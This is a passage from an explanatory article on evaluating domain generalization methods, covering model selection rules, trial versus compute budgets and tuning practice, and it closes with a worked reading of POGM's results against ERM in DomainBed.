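If IRM gets a better selection rule than ERM, readers can't tell whether a gain comes from IRM or from the rule. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the rule as part of the method. Using the same rule for every method can also favour one over another, as training-domain validation does on Colored MNIST.

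Researchers can settle much of this by applying both rules to both methods. Suppose IRM's inventors propose a new rule that uses only training domains. ERM can use the rule too, so they can report four scores, one for each method under each rule. If ERM improves as much as IRM, the contribution is the rule. This comparison often needs no extra training, because the new rule can choose among models that are already trained.

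Scores from oracle selection belong in a separate table, because they rely on labels that the task doesn't allow.

#### Equal trials or equal compute

Twenty trials take more compute for some methods than for others, but when the difference in speed is small, it hardly matters whether a comparison gives methods equal trials or equal compute. A DGSAM step takes about one and a half times as long as an ERM step, so with equal compute ERM would get 30 trials for every 20 of DGSAM. In a random search, going from 20 draws to 30 raises the expected maximum by only 0.17 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point under the assumptions used earlier for 10 draws.

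The choice between equal trials and equal compute matters a lot when methods use very different amounts of compute. DiWA used about 15 times the compute of ERM++, and someone with that much compute could train many ERM networks and average their predictions. A comparison that matches only the number of trials would leave out this alternative. A practitioner with a fixed budget should want equal compute, while a researcher who wants to know whether a penalty helps can reasonably accept equal trials.

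Equal trials can also be unfair to complicated methods. Suppose that a method works well only if every hyperparameter falls in the better half of its range. The chance that at least one of 20 random draws manages this with *k* hyperparameters is

$$1-\left(1-2^{-k}\right)^{20}$$

The chance is 72% with ERM's four hyperparameters and 0.5% with the 12 that CRO searches. The assumption is too strict, because most hyperparameters matter little, but the calculation shows how quickly 20 draws cover less of the search space as hyperparameters are added.

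Inventors can compensate by narrowing the ranges. None of CRO's ranges spans more than a factor of ten, whereas DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight from a range spanning a factor of a million. CRO and IRM appear in the same table with 20 settings each, but it isn't obvious which had the better search. Counting trials without looking at the ranges can therefore mislead in either direction.

#### Who should do the tuning

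A method's inventors know it best, so their results come closer to what it can do. They also have the most to gain from a high score, and they have usually seen test results during development. A neutral group has less reason to favour any method, but it may choose poor hyperparameter ranges or misread the original code. MMD's range in DomainBed and the changes Lu and colleagues made to LAG and DDLearn may be examples of these problems.

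When a method's inventors tune it, the result estimates what experts can achieve with it, while the result of tuning by outsiders is closer to what a practitioner will get. If the two results differ by several points, the method is hard to tune or its published description is incomplete.

As a compromise, the inventors of each method could supply the code and the search ranges, and a neutral group could then run every method on datasets that the inventors haven't used. The inventors then couldn't adjust the ranges to the test results or complain that outsiders chose them badly. Zaveri did something similar alone by fixing a selection rule before testing it on two new datasets. The main obstacle is that the field relies on a few familiar datasets, so hardly any are new to an experienced group.

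### How to read a results table

Most readers can't rerun anything, but they can find many problems in a published table by checking a few things in order:

1. Find the selection rule, and compare only scores that the same rule produced.
2. Compare the baseline's scores with well-known published ones. If they match to the last digit, the authors probably copied them.
3. List the differences between the two setups, especially the backbone, pretrained weights and training length.
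4. Subtract the baseline on each dataset separately.
5. Compare the gaps with their standard errors.
6. Look for missing rows, such as the baseline with the same general techniques.
7. Search the appendix and the smaller experiments for the same method under stricter conditions.

In the main table for POGM, for example, Do and colleagues report an average of 71.7% for POGM and 68.7% for ERM. The next table shows these scores alongside results from one of their smaller experiments, in which they varied the step size of POGM's combined update. The last row is ERM in DomainBed.

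| | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POGM, main table, test-domain selection | 66.3 | 97.9 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 70.0 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 71.7 |
| ERM, main table, test-domain selection | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |
| POGM, step size 0.5, test-domain selection | 64.7 | 97.8 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 70.5 |
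| POGM, step size 0.5, training-domain validation | 51.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 85.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 40.0 | 66.9 |
| ERM, DomainBed, training-domain validation | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |

**Selection rule.** The main table uses test-domain selection for both POGM and ERM, so the 3.0-point gap is at least between scores selected the same way. Comparing POGM's 71.7% with the more familiar 66.6% for ERM would inflate the gap to 5.1 points.

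Do and colleagues write that they trained all methods with 20 settings and the same number of steps. But the seven scores for ERM, the baseline, are identical to DomainBed's scores under oracle selection. A new run would almost certainly differ somewhere, so they probably copied the scores. If so, the 3.0-point gap is measured against previously published results and may include a difference in setup.

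Do and colleagues' appendix lists a ResNet-18 for POGM on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, while DomainBed's ERM used a ResNet-50. If that is correct, the comparison is unfair to POGM, because ERM scores about six points lower on PACS with the smaller network. But elsewhere they refer to a ResNet-50 when they discuss these datasets. They also report training for 100 epochs, which normally means 100 passes over the data, whereas DomainBed trained ERM for fewer than two passes over DomainNet. The longer training would favour POGM, but readers can't tell which effect is larger.

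**Datasets.** POGM leads ERM on all seven datasets, but Colored MNIST accounts for 8.5 of the 21.4 points those leads add up to. Its lead on the other six averages 2.2 points. On the familiar image datasets, its largest leads are 4.4 points on VLCS and 3.6 on OfficeHome.

Do and colleagues report small standard errors. POGM's lead of 1.8 points on Terra Incognita is about three times its standard error, and its lead on VLCS is about 14 times. Two or three repeats give only a rough estimate of the standard error, but chance differences between seeds are a less serious concern here than the setup.

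In another experiment, adding SWAD to POGM raises its PACS score from 88.4% to 91.2%. The table has no row for ERM + SWAD under the same selection rule, so readers can't tell what POGM adds to SWAD. The same table lists 70.0% for POGM on VLCS, but the main table gives that score for OfficeHome, so the column is probably mislabeled.

The step-size experiment is the most informative part of the paper for this purpose because it tests POGM under both test-domain selection and training-domain validation. With a step size of 0.5, POGM leads ERM by 1.8 points under test-domain selection but by only 0.3 under training-domain validation. Test-domain selection helps POGM more than ERM, mostly on Colored MNIST, where it adds 13.3 points to POGM's score and 6.3 to ERM's. Under training-domain validation, POGM still leads by 1.9 points on VLCS and 1.3 on OfficeHome, but it trails by 0.9 on DomainNet.

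The 0.3 points could understate POGM's advantage, since the main table probably reflects a fuller search than an experiment with one fixed step size. They could also overstate it, because 0.5 was the best of the three step sizes tested. With step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01, POGM averaged 65.7% and 64.6% under training-domain validation, both below ERM. The appendix gives 0.01 as the standard setting, so it is unclear what produced the 71.7%. Running ERM in POGM's setup and choosing both models by training-domain validation would show how much of the lead comes from the method.
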